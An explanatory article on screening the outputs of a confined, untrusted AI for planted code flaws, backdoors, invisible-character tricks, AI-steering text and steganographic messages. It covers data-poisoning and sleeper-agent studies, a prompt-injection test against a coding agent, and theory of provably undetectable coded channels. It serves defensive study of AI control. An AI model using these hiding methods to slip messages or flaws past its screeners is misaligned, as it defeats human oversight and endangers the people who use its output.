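# Screening the outputs of an untrusted AI for hidden payloads, planted code flaws and coded messages

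## Why the output of an isolated AI has to be screened

Operators can limit what an AI system can do by isolating it, which means running it on computers with no network connection and giving it no tools for acting outside them. This is also called boxing or confinement. Isolation deliberately leaves one way out, the system's output, because people run the system to use what it makes. Engineers may install its software, a factory may build its design, or an official may follow its plan. Screening means checking or changing the output before anyone uses it, on the assumption that the AI may have hidden something in it.

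Suppose a company isolates an AI system and asks it to write a file-parsing library, which is code that other programs use to open documents and turn their contents into data. The company's engineers will install the library in a dozen products. A parser is a good test case because anyone who can send the company a document can choose what the library reads.

In this example, the AI is the producer and the library is its artefact. An artefact is anything the AI produces that people take out and use, such as code, a design, a data set, a plan or a text. The screener checks or changes the artefact before it is released to the engineers, and may be a person, a program or an AI model that the company trusts. The receiver, if there is one, is whoever could decode a message hidden in the artefact once it is outside, such as a human accomplice, another AI or a later copy of the producer.

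### What a library could carry

A payload is hidden content with an effect the user did not ask for. The most familiar kind acts when someone runs it. For example, the producer could plant a flaw in the parser. A planted flaw is a deliberate defect made to look like honest work, such as a length check that is off by one. If a chosen input triggers the flaw, such as one particular malformed document, it is a backdoor. Physical designs can carry the same kind of flaw, such as a valve drawn so that it fails at one pressure.

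Human attackers already do this to software that people trust. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), two versions of the package, which is downloaded about 190,000 times a month, appeared on 17 November 2026 with code that stole access keys from developers' machines. The code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the framework, and the framework still worked as usual. Three security firms caught the bad versions, but Eric Paulsen of Coder told Help Net Security that by the time anyone checks such a package, the code has already run. A company that installs the parser before reviewing it takes the same risk, and testing whether the parser reads documents correctly might not reveal the problem.

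A library can also be harmless to everyone who installs it and still carry a coded message, which is information hidden in an innocent-looking artefact for a receiver who knows the code. Hiding information this way is called steganography. Programmers make thousands of free choices, such as whether to name a variable "count" or "total", and a producer that made those choices according to a code could deliver a bit with each. The feature that holds the payload is called the carrier, and its capacity is the number of bits it can deliver to the receiver after screening. The producer might send the contents of confidential documents, if the company supplied some for developing the parser, or notes to a later copy of itself, which might read the published source code.

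An output can also contain text that steers whoever reads it, without a secret code or an accomplice. The comments, manual and summary of changes that come with a software library could persuade a reviewer to accept a risky setting. The reader is now often an AI. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's security team built a malicious library that left instructions for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in a file that the agent trusts. The instructions were to slow a program down and leave the change out of the agent's summary for human reviewers. OpenAI concluded that the attack adds no significant risk beyond that of a compromised library. That is fair for this test, since the library was already running code, but a screener who reads only the code would still miss text written to steer its readers.

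### Lampson's bill and Simmons's warden

Computer scientists met the problem long before there was an AI to isolate. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who hands private data to a program, the "service", that somebody else wrote. Even if the customer controls everything the service may read and change, it can injure him in two ways: it may not do what its owner advertised, or it may leak his data to its owner. Bad work at least leaves evidence, in the form of wrong answers. A leak generally leaves none. (The comfort about evidence is thinner with a backdoor, since the parser gives right answers on every document but the attacker's.)

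Lampson listed routes by which a service might leak information. Most run through shared files, messages to other programs and the load on the machine, and an AI on a sealed computer loses nearly all of them. The route closest to an AI's artefact is the bill. The service's owner must get a copy of it, and the service can encode information in the figures. Lampson reckoned that a suitably restricted form of bill would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that cutting it to zero would take much more. His remedy was to have the customer determine the bill from published rules, so that the service had nothing left to choose. That works for a bill but mostly can't for a parsing library, because engineers who could determine every character of the code in advance would have no use for the AI. They are left with a less demanding alternative that Lampson offered for channels nobody had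 intended for communication, such as the load on the machine, which is to accept some leakage and put a bound on the channel's capacity.

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, gave the problem its best-known form in 1984. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters, but he reads every one and passes on only those that look innocent. He also hopes to pass off a forged letter as real, so the prisoners insist on authenticating each letter, and they hide their escape plans in the authentication data.

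Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains the trick with a single bit. The prisoners use a cipher in which every message has two encrypted forms. Both decrypt to the same innocent message under the warden's key, so he correctly concludes that the message itself hides nothing. But the sender signals a 0 or a 1 by choosing which form to send. The receiver, who shares the sender's two secret encryption keys, reads the bit by encrypting the message again with each key and checking which result matches the form that arrived.

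*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the idea of a subliminal channel to an arms control protocol that the United States was considering in 1978. The protocol would have let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one of the 1,000 silos, and the signature schemes in the 1985 paper could carry far more, with as much hidden text as open text. Simmons argued that detecting the channel would be as hard as breaking the scheme, but J. M. Pollard broke one of the two schemes within a week of the talk, so the argument did not imply that detection would be very hard in that case.

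The company's screener has the warden's job with a further handicap. Simmons's warden knew what the message ought to be and could compare. Nobody knows in advance what the parser's code ought to be. On the other hand, a channel that nobody can detect may still be one that somebody can close: *Collusion-Free Protocols* *Collusion-Free Protocols*

 proves as much for a broad class of games.

### Why the producer might be hostile

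An isolated AI may have aims of its own. Training rewards behaviour, so a model that behaves well wherever its makers look may do so for reasons they did not intend. Nobody can determine those reasons by reading the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, the way an auditor reads source code. Models have planted flaws in code in researchers' tests, so the ability, at least, is real.

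An attacker may also have poisoned the model's training by planting examples in the data that teach it a rule the attacker chose. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a conditional instruction to do what the attacker wants when a trigger phrase appears. The model behaves normally at almost all other times. Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how poisoned data sets and poisoned copies of a model can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

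In *Kerkoporta*, a study that shares three authors with that report, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) poisoned two openly downloadable models and ran them in three coding tools. When the trigger appeared, the models issued the attacker's command in up to 96.2% of cases. The poisoned models kept their performance on ordinary tasks, and some beat the clean original on standard benchmarks, which gives a victim a reason to choose the poisoned version.

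That attacker controlled the last stage of training, whereas the one in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) could only add documents to the web text from which a model first learns. The researchers trained three small models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poison, then trained them further on clean data. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts containing one type of trigger, but on only 10.5% of prompts containing another. It never issued the command on a standard set of ordinary prompts, and the poisoned models' general test scores stayed within a point of the clean model's. Success rose steeply with size, though all three models are tiny by current standards and the trend may not hold. The trend also fits poorly with a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security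 Institute and Anthropic, which needed no more than 250 tampered documents and found the same success rate at every model size, according to ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*.

An attacker can tamper with a model without training it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable model into one that waits for a trigger. The attacker must be able to change the stored weights, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) lists a compromised account or storage system among the ways to gain that access. So a company that trained its producer in-house is exposed too. Detecting the edit reliably requires comparing the weights with the originals.

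Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems, notes that the most successful operations are the ones nobody hears about and that victims have reasons to keep quiet. But the poisoning experiments measured commands that an agent ran on a connected machine, and such a command would achieve little on an isolated one. It is reasonable to infer that a trigger could also make a model write a flawed parser, but these experiments did not measure that.

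### What decides how hard screening is

If nobody outside is looking for a coded message, bits hidden in variable names do no harm, and the screener can concentrate on code flaws and steering text. A receiver is more likely when a human attacker has poisoned or tampered with the AI, because the attacker could be looking for the message. An AI with its own aims might have only later copies of itself to write to.

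A receiver that shares no secret with the producer has to rely on a code that others could guess, and a screener can try those codes too. Simmons's prisoners shared secret keys, so the warden could read all their messages without learning what was hidden in them. Even if isolation keeps an AI from agreeing on a key with anyone, a later copy has the same weights and may settle on the same convention. Someone who poisoned the AI's training could also have taught it a convention.

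A screen is also easier to evade if the producer knows how it works. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, responds to a proposal to have AI agents audit model weights. He says that catching modifications researchers made for an experiment does not show that the audit would catch an attacker who designed around it. The same objection applies to a screen for artefacts. A producer that has read about the screen in its training data, or can work out what a sensible company would use, will choose a carrier that the screen ignores.

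Finally, the chance that a payload gets through rises with the number of attempts. Hu and colleagues counted success over 32 tries because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one of them to work. Suppose a screen misses one payload in twenty, its misses are independent, and the producer puts a payload in each of twenty artefacts. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company permanently shuts the producer down at the first catch, the chance falls to 5%, because the producer gets a second attempt only if the first payload has already got through. Coded messages accumulate in a similar way. Lampson pointed out that a suitable encoding can send information reliably, though slowly, through a channel however faint and noisy it is.

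### Misses and false alarms

Shutting down at the first catch makes sense only if a flag usually means a payload, and often it doesn't. Take a screen that examines 1,010 artefacts, ten of which carry payloads (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carries a payload | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of payload-carrying artefacts that the screen releases, here 1 in 10, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean artefacts that it flags, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Only nine of the 59 flagged artefacts, about 15%, contain payloads, and that share falls as payloads become rarer. Somebody has to examine the other 50 or throw away good work. A claim that a screen "can detect" payloads therefore means little without both rates. Kirkwood's other complaint to ITPro was that Microsoft's recommendation included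 neither.

Many screens give each artefact a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but raises false positives. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen artefact with a payload scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

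A detector's AUROC can hide how many payloads it would miss, which is what a screener most needs to know. Ten payloads and 1,000 clean artefacts make 10,000 pairs, so a detector that ranks 9,500 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.95. One such detector might rank nine payloads above every clean artefact and the tenth below 500 of them, so it can catch nine out of ten with no false positives. Another might rank all ten payloads below the same 50 clean artefacts, so the screener cannot catch any of them without also flagging those 50. A published AUROC therefore needs a miss rate beside it, measured at a false-positive rate the company could tolerate.

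## Where a payload can sit in text and software

The parsing library reaches the company as a folder containing source code, a manual with a few pictures, tests, and a script that builds the program. A payload can sit in the data around a file's main content, in invisible characters, in the spacing, wording or logic, or in other software that the library calls. The outer layers can hold a lot of data, but a screener can usually clean them without harming the library. Cleaning is harder in the wording and logic, where the choices that could carry a payload also make the library useful.

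### Files and pictures

A file's metadata is information about the file, such as its author's name, dates and comments. It doesn't appear when someone simply opens the file, and some formats allow comments long enough to hold a whole document. A file's stated type or size can also be false. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a catalogue of threats to coding agents, includes programs renamed as text files and archives that declare false sizes. Other archives, when unpacked, write files outside the folder the user chose.

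A picture can hide a payload. A digital picture records the colour of each dot as numbers, and changing the last binary digit of a number alters the colour too little for the eye to notice. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 dots, with three numbers for each, can therefore hide 3 million bits, or 375 kilobytes, which is enough for a malicious program. The Duqu malware of 2011 hid data stolen from industrial manufacturers in JPEG images, and Stegoloader hid program code in PNG images. Malware hidden in a picture does nothing until another program extracts and runs it, so a screener can look for that program as well as the picture.

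### Characters that nobody sees

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character so that computers can store text, includes many characters with no visible shape. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of 235 control and formatting characters left no visible trace when tested in a terminal, a text document and a data file. Because there are 130 to choose from, each hidden character can carry seven bits.

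Variation selectors, which specify a different style for the character before them, can hold slightly more data. They have no visible effect on most characters, and *Smuggling arbitrary data through an emoji* (Butler, 2025) showed that they can attach hidden data to any character. Each selector can store one byte, according to TechRadar's *Not even emoji are safe from hackers*, and the hidden data survives copying and pasting. Any number of selectors can follow one letter, but they add to the file's size, so a file far larger than its visible text is suspicious.

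Attackers already use invisible characters to hide code. Makari (2026), in *Glassworm Is Back*, describes a campaign that hid working malware this way in at least 151 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2026. A reviewer saw what looked like an empty piece of quoted text, but a short decoder beside it turned the hidden characters into code and ran it. The surrounding changes were small fixes in each project's own style. Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* reports that the security firm that found the campaign suspects the attackers used language models to write these fixes.

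The firm got its count by searching for the decoder, which was visible. That search would not find a coded message, because the receiver can keep the decoder separate from the message.

### Code that displays one way and runs another

Invisible characters can also change what a program does without any decoder. A compiler, which turns source code into a program a machine can run, reads characters in the order the file stores them. Unicode has control characters that change the display order, which writers need when they mix English with Hebrew or Arabic. In *Trojan Source*, first made public in 2021, Boucher and Anderson placed these characters inside comments and quoted text, where most compilers accept them. The line on the screen then became an anagram of the line in the file, and both were valid code.

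In one example, a reviewer sees code that checks whether the user is an administrator. The compiler treats the check as part of a comment and skips it, so the program greets everybody as an administrator. The attack worked in all 12 languages tested, including C, Java, Python and Rust.

Lookalike letters can do similar damage. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) gives a short program that appears to set a whole table of numbers to zero but clears only the diagonal. The "i" in one line is a Cyrillic letter, so the compiler treats it as a different name.

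Boucher and Anderson warned 19 software suppliers before publishing, and nine committed to a fix. GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and the editor Visual Studio Code now make the reordering characters visible. The Rust compiler rejects them unless the programmer writes them as visible codes, and the GCC compiler warns about misuse by default. GCC's warnings were hard to follow at first because they reprinted the scrambled line, as LWN's *Malcolm* recounts, but GCC 12 spells out the hidden characters. The makers of LLVM, another family of compilers, put the check in a separate tool to keep compiling fast, and the Java team said editors should handle the problem. Approval windows need the same care as editors, because someone who approves a coding agent's command may be approving a different command from the one displayed, as *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* points out.

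Boucher and Anderson call banning the characters the simplest defence, though they prefer to forbid only those that are opened and never closed. The Unicode Consortium argues against a ban because people who program in Hebrew or Arabic need the characters, and recommends instead that editors display code according to its structure. The Consortium's objection matters for a tool used worldwide, but much less for a company that can tell its AI to write the parser in plain English letters.

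False alarms also add little manual checking. GitHub searched more than a billion code changes from 2021 for unclosed characters and found 7,444 matches, fewer than one per 100,000 changes. Of these matches, 98.8% were harmless.

A list of forbidden characters also has to be complete. In 2021 the compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, already rejected some of the reordering characters but let others through, so the attack still worked. Later attackers switched to different characters. Endor Labs, a software security company, notes that the extensions in Glassworm's October 2025 campaign, which were downloaded more than 35,000 times, used variation selectors, a class that had drawn less attention than the one in *Trojan Source*. A short list of permitted characters avoids this problem because it blocks every character that isn't on it.

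### Spacing and layout

Unicode has 17 characters that display as a space of some width. *Innamark* (Hellmeier, Norkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested them in text files, Word documents, PDFs, emails and chat messages, and found five that looked ordinary and survived in most places. Its method uses one of the five to mark where the message starts and the other four to carry data, so each space between words holds 2 bits. It could hide about 93 bytes in Wikipedia articles averaging 2,514 characters. The paper labels that figure as bits, but an article of that length has around 400 spaces, which at 2 bits each come to roughly 100 bytes.

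One method replaces every ordinary space in a text with a different space character. The number of characters stays the same and a reader sees no difference, but a program can detect the change immediately because no ordinary spaces remain. Older tools add tabs and spaces at the ends of lines, with no fixed limit on how many. Source code can also carry a payload in its indentation and blank lines. Such a payload is easy to remove because programmers already use automatic formatters that impose one layout on all code.

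### Wording

A formatter doesn't change the words in a text, so word choice can still carry a payload. Suppose the parser's manual has 40 places where two words would do equally well, such as "begin" or "start". The producer can use the first word of each pair for 0 and the second for 1. Each choice holds one bit, so the 40 choices can hold at most 40 bits, or 5 bytes. A place with *n* equally good options holds log₂ *n* bits, so four options give 2 bits.

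Five bytes spell only one five-letter word, but they hold four times what Simmons needed to pick out one missile silo in a thousand, and a long manual has far more than 40 such places. However, few pairs of words are equally good. If ordinary writers choose "start" nine times in ten, a producer that matches that habit gets only about 0.47 bits from the choice, and 40 such places hold about 19 bits. Some texts leave even less room, and Hellmeier and colleagues reject synonyms as a carrier for legal documents because a small change of wording can have a large legal effect.

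### Facts and their order

A message can also be hidden in the content a text includes and the order in which it appears. If the ten sections of a manual make sense in any order, they can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, which is enough to encode 21 bits. The choice of examples can also encode information. The manual looks ordinary to a reader, and a screener who rewords every sentence but keeps the outline leaves the message intact.

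An AI can do harm by choosing what to include and what to leave out, even without a coded message. If a manual explains a risky setting's advantages but omits its one danger, an engineer may switch it on. Counting bits doesn't measure this kind of payload, since a single omission can change a decision.

### Program logic

A planted flaw can be as small as one missing character. Boucher and Anderson describe an attempt to insert a backdoor into the core of an operating system by changing "==" to "=". In C, "==" compares two values, while "=" overwrites the first with the second. A line that seemed to check for the "root" user, who has full control of the system, would instead have granted root's powers. Experienced developers noticed the change and stopped it.

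Programmers have held contests in writing such flaws, which they call underhanded code. Common tricks include replacing numbers with letters that resemble them and reading or writing just past the end of a block of memory. A reviewer either mistakes the flaw for an accident or misses it. Unlike in *Trojan Source*, the screen shows everything the compiler reads, so filtering characters won't help.

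A program's logic can also carry coded messages. Programmers can write most loops and conditions in several ways with the same result, and each choice holds about one bit, as word choices do in text.

### Constants and keys

Software contains fixed values, including conversion tables, test data and sometimes the secret keys that protect communications. These look like long strings of meaningless characters, and often they should. A string of 100 random letters and digits can hold about 595 bits, or 74 bytes, and properly encrypted text looks just as random, so a hidden message could pass for an ordinary value. A key can also be a payload itself, because an attacker who knows the key a program uses can get past its encryption.

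Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, tested whether an attacker could choose such a key in advance. They replaced a fifth of a set of 1,000 coding questions and answers with copies of one trigger question, whose answer was encryption code containing the attacker's key. They then trained Gemini Nano, a small Google model, further on this set. At the two largest of five training settings, the model reproduced a 100-character key in full when it met the trigger. It did not reproduce any part of the key in response to other questions.

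No run returned a longer key in full. The best run returned 59 characters of a 1,000-character key and 24 of a 10,000-character one. The model would be very unlikely to produce the longer keys even if it picked its words with some randomness, though Lin and colleagues suggest that it might. In their own results for the 1,000-character key, the best model gave each correct token (the chunk of text a model writes in one step) an average probability of about 0.89. If the answer takes 500 tokens, the chance of getting all of them right is less than one in 10²⁴.

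Further training on clean examples removed the keys completely. In earlier work on backdoored models, however, safety training did not remove the backdoors. Lin and colleagues note that their trigger was unlike anything in the clean data, which may explain the difference. An AI with aims of its own would not need a trained trigger, because it could pick a key that a later copy of itself would also pick.

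### Dependencies and build scripts

Most software relies on other software. One line in the parser's list of dependencies can make the engineers' computers download a whole library, while a reviewer sees only a name and a version number. This carrier has no meaningful capacity limit because the payload is stored elsewhere. An isolated producer can't publish a malicious library itself, so it needs an accomplice or an existing malicious library. Lin and colleagues, who trained a model to repeat a key, warn that an attacker could use the same method to make a model recommend particular libraries and links.

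The build script, which assembles the program, is easy to overlook because users never see it. It runs on the developers' machines with their access rights, often before anyone has tested the code. The compiler it calls can also insert flaws into a program whose source code is clean.

### Text for an AI reader

Text in a software library can steer an AI model that reads it, as NVIDIA's test with Codex showed. Language models receive their user's request and the document they are working on as one stream of text, and they cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions that appear in the document.

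Text meant for an AI reader can be invisible to people. A model receives the stored characters rather than how they look on a screen, so a human and an AI reviewer can read different things in the same file. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how well GPT models understand code, covers four causes of this difference: reordered text, invisible characters, lookalike characters, and backspaces that erase text from view. Instructions may also sit in metadata, in white text on a white page, or in an innocent-looking comment, such as a note that someone has already checked a module. The danger is greatest when the AI reader is the company's own screener.

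The table matches each layer with the screens that address it.

| Layer | Possible payload | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Files, metadata and pictures | Disguised programs; large amounts of hidden data | Accept few file types; strip metadata; remove or re-encode pictures |
| Characters | Hidden data; code that runs differently from how it looks | Permit only a short list of characters |
| Spacing and layout | Coded message, about 2 bits per space | Reformat automatically |
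| Wording | Coded message, at most 1 bit per choice between two words | Have a trusted model rewrite the text; test its statistics |
| Facts and their order | Coded message; misleading omission | Fix the outline in advance; check the content against other sources |
| Program logic | Planted flaw or backdoor; coded message | Review, test or prove the code; rebuild it independently |
| Constants and keys | Key known to an attacker; encrypted data | Generate keys without the producer; require a derivation for other constants |
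| Dependencies and build scripts | Malicious code from elsewhere | Permit only approved libraries and versions; write the build script in-house |
| Text for an AI reader | Instructions that steer a model | Remove invisible text and needless comments; limit what the reading model can do |

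## When a coded message cannot be detected

A coded message in the parser's manual may leave statistical traces. If ordinary writers choose "start" over "begin" nine times in ten and the manual uses the two equally, a screener has reason to suspect a message. But a producer that knows how often ordinary writers use each word can match those frequencies and still send a message. In the best case for the producer, no test of the text's statistics can do better than guessing.

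### How far coded texts differ from clean ones

A cover text carries no message and a stego text carries one. Each kind has a probability distribution, which gives the chance of every possible text. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated detection as a choice between two hypotheses: the text came from the cover distribution C, or it came from the stego distribution S. He measured how far apart they are by their relative entropy:

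D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) · log₂ [C(x) / S(x)]

The sum runs over every possible text x. The ratio is how often x occurs among clean texts divided by how often it occurs among coded ones, and its logarithm measures, in bits, the evidence that x is clean. D is the average of this evidence over clean texts. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Cachin calls a scheme perfectly secure when D is zero.

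Suppose ordinary manuals use "begin" and "start" equally often in their opening sentence, but a clumsy code makes "begin" appear 68% of the time. Then D = 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.68) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.32), which is about 0.1 bits.

### The limit on any detector

Whatever a detector computes, it ends by sorting texts into two piles, flagged and released. Let *a* be its false-positive rate and *b* its miss rate. A clean text lands in the flagged pile with probability *a*, and a coded text lands there with probability 1 − *b*. The relative entropy between these two-pile distributions is

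d(a, b) = a · log₂ [a / (1 − b)] + (1 − a) · log₂ [(1 − a) / b]

Sorting discards information, since the detector treats all the texts in a pile alike. A standard result, the log-sum inequality, makes this exact. Within either pile, the sum of C(x) · log₂ [C(x)/S(x)] is at least as large as the same expression worked out once from the pile's totals. Adding the two piles gives

d(a, b) ≤ D(C‖S)

If the detector never flags a clean text, *a* is 0 and the left side becomes log₂(1/b), so the miss rate *b* is at least 2⁻ᴰ. This limit applies even to a detector with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of both distributions.

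When D = 0, d(*a*, *b*) is also 0, which happens only if *a* = 1 − *b*. A detector that flags 5% of clean texts then catches 5% of coded ones, the same as flagging at random. When D = 0.1, a detector with no false positives misses at least 2^(−0.1), or 93%, of coded texts, and one with a 5% false positive rate catches at most about 17%. Real detectors may perform worse than these limits. In the opening-sentence example, a detector with no false positives catches nothing, because clean manuals use both words too.

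The D of several independent choices is the sum of their separate values, so small differences add up. At the 40 places in the manual where ordinary writers choose "start" nine times in ten, a producer that used "start" and "begin" equally would add 0.53 bits each time, or 21 bits in all. The floor on the miss rate would then fall below one in 2 million. A simple count that flagged every manual with 12 or more uses of "begin" would catch 99.7% of the coded manuals and flag about 0.04% of the clean ones.

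A definition of security therefore has to limit D itself. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin criticise Cachin's looser definition for long texts, which requires only that D divided by the text's length shrink towards zero. D can still grow without limit, and then the screener's error rate falls to zero even though the scheme counts as perfectly secure under Cachin's definition.

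### How a text can carry a message and have D = 0

Suppose again that ordinary manuals open with "begin" or "start" equally often, and that the producer has encrypted its message so that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the producer writes "begin" for 0 and "start" for 1, "begin" still opens half of the manuals. The receiver learns a full bit from each manual, but the screener can't distinguish these manuals from clean ones by their opening words.

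This way of pairing bits with words is a coupling, which means a joint distribution whose separate totals match two distributions fixed in advance. Here the total for each bit and each word must be 50%. According to *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota et al., 2024), a scheme is perfectly secure exactly when it comes from a coupling of messages and cover texts. This is because any scheme pairs messages with texts in some proportions, and the message totals always match the distribution of messages the producer sends. The text totals match the cover distribution exactly when the scheme is perfectly secure.

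The toy choice allows many couplings. Three of them are:

| What the producer does | 0 and "begin" | 0 and "start" | 1 and "begin" | 1 and "start" | Bits the receiver learns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always follows the code | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1 |
| Follows it four times in five | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.28 |
| Ignores it | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

"Begin" appears half the time in every row, so all three pairings have D = 0, but they send different amounts of information. The amount the receiver learns is the entropy of the bit plus the entropy of the word, minus the joint entropy of the pair. The first two entropies are the same in every pairing, so the pairing with the lowest joint entropy sends the most. Finding that pairing exactly is impractical for large problems, but Sokota and colleagues offer an approximation that works for the enormous number of texts a language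 model could write.

### Hiding from a screener with limited computing power

Encryption makes a message perfectly random only if the key is as long as the message. With a shorter key, a screener with unlimited time could try every key. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) set a more practical standard, which requires only that nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can tell coded texts from clean ones.

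They defined it through a game. The warden first draws as many clean texts as he likes. He then submits messages of his choice to a machine, which either hides them using a secret key or ignores them and returns clean text of the same length. He has to say which machine he has. His advantage is the chance that he answers "coded" when the machine is hiding messages, minus the chance that he does so when it is not, or (1 − *b*) − *a* in the notation above. A scheme is secure if this advantage stays below a tiny limit for every warden with bounded time and a bounded number of questions. The warden may know everything about the scheme except the key.

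Hopper, von Ahn and Langford published a longer version in 2009 with a scheme simple enough to follow by hand. The sender and receiver share a key to a function that turns any paragraph into a 0 or a 1, apparently at random. To send a 0, the sender drafts a paragraph and keeps it if the function gives 0. If the function gives 1, the sender drafts a second paragraph and uses that one instead, whatever its result.

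If the function were truly random, the producer would keep the first draft half the time and the second draft otherwise, regardless of their content. Each possible paragraph would then be exactly as likely to appear as in clean text. A warden who could detect the real scheme could therefore distinguish its keyed function from a random one, and so break the cryptography behind it.

The kept paragraph gives the right bit about three times in four, so the producer repeats each bit over several paragraphs and the receiver takes the majority. With 25 paragraphs per bit, the majority is wrong about 0.3% of the time.

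Hopper and colleagues proved that, given a way to draw ordinary texts, secure schemes exist if and only if one-way functions do. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist. But a sender that can only draw drafts and inspect them needs far more drafts to fit more bits into each block. Packing 20 bits into one block takes about a million drafts, and the 2009 paper shows that no scheme of this general kind can do much better.

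A language model can avoid this drawback because it computes the probability of every possible next token. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) treats the whole message as one number. In its example, a 16-bit message is the number 20,219 on a line from 0 to 65,536. The first candidate token has a probability of 0.65, so it gets the first 65% of the line. The number falls in that stretch, so the sender writes that token. The sender then divides the stretch among the candidates for the second token in the same way, and repeats this until the stretch identifies a single number. A receiver with the same model and prompt can retrace the steps to recover the message.

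This simple version distorts the probabilities slightly, so Yan and Murawaki have the sender shift the number before each step by a random amount that both sides derive from a shared key. The number is then equally likely to land anywhere in the stretch, and each token appears with exactly the probability the model gave it. The method used about 100% of the available entropy and hid up to 1,555 bits per second with GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

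### How much a text can carry

Entropy measures how unpredictable a text is. The receiver learns the message only from the text, so he can't learn more bits than the text's entropy. Under perfect security, that entropy equals the entropy of clean texts. If clean manuals never varied, a coded manual would have to be identical to them and could carry no message.

For this reason, the 40 uneven word choices hold at most 19 bits, and a producer that encodes its message one choice at a time conveys much less. For example, it could write "start" for every 0 and, for every 1, write "begin" one time in five and "start" otherwise. "Begin" would then appear in the usual 10% of cases, but the receiver would learn only 0.11 bits per choice instead of 0.47. Spreading a long message over many choices recovers most of the difference. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a perfectly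 secure scheme that approaches the entropy limit as blocks of text get longer. To use it, the producer needs to know only one thing about the cover distribution, which is a limit on how far back each item depends on earlier ones.

These figures assume a passive warden, who reads the text and passes it on unchanged. An active warden also alters it. Hopper and colleagues recount that postal censors in the Second World War did this by deleting innocent-looking sentences at random. Wang and Moulin model such a warden as a noisy line between sender and receiver, and noise reduces the number of bits that can get through reliably.

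Suppose each of the manual's 40 choices is between two equally likely words, so that together they hold 40 bits. If the screener swaps each word for its partner with a probability of 10%, the capacity falls to about 21 bits. At 25% it falls to about 7.5 bits, and at 50% to zero, because the screener is then choosing each word at random.

In practice the screener has to leave the text usable, which restricts the changes he can make. Hopper and colleagues describe this restriction by a number δ, the largest share of ordinary texts that any single text could replace under the permitted changes. A scheme meant to survive every restriction of that strength, on every kind of text, can reliably send at most log₂(1/δ) bits per text. If the most widely usable paragraph could replace a quarter of all ordinary paragraphs, the limit is 2 bits per paragraph. If it could replace all of them, no message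 can be sent reliably. Hopper and colleagues show how to build a scheme that survives the changes when δ is below 1, although they call their first version most likely impractical.

### Undetectable messages can still be removed

Rewriting can destroy a hidden message even if the message is provably undetectable. Hopper and colleagues had to limit the warden's changes because an unrestricted warden could replace every text with a fresh one drawn from the same distribution, which would destroy any hidden message. In the toy case, the screener flips a coin to choose between "begin" and "start" each time either word appears. He never finds out whether the manual held a message, but the receiver gets nothing from those words.

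A scheme can also be easy to detect and hard to remove. A producer might repeat one bit in every paragraph so conspicuously that any statistical test would flag the manual. The bit would still survive light editing because many copies would remain. Screeners therefore need separate evidence about detection and removal.

A fresh draw removes a message only from the parts it replaces, so choosing synonyms by coin flip would not remove a message encoded in the order of the manual's sections. To replace everything, the company would need a trusted source of equally good manuals and parsers, which it doesn't have. Experiments are needed to measure how much of a message survives a realistic rewrite. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, still lists theoretical limits for paraphrasing as an open problem.

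### When the sender is an AI

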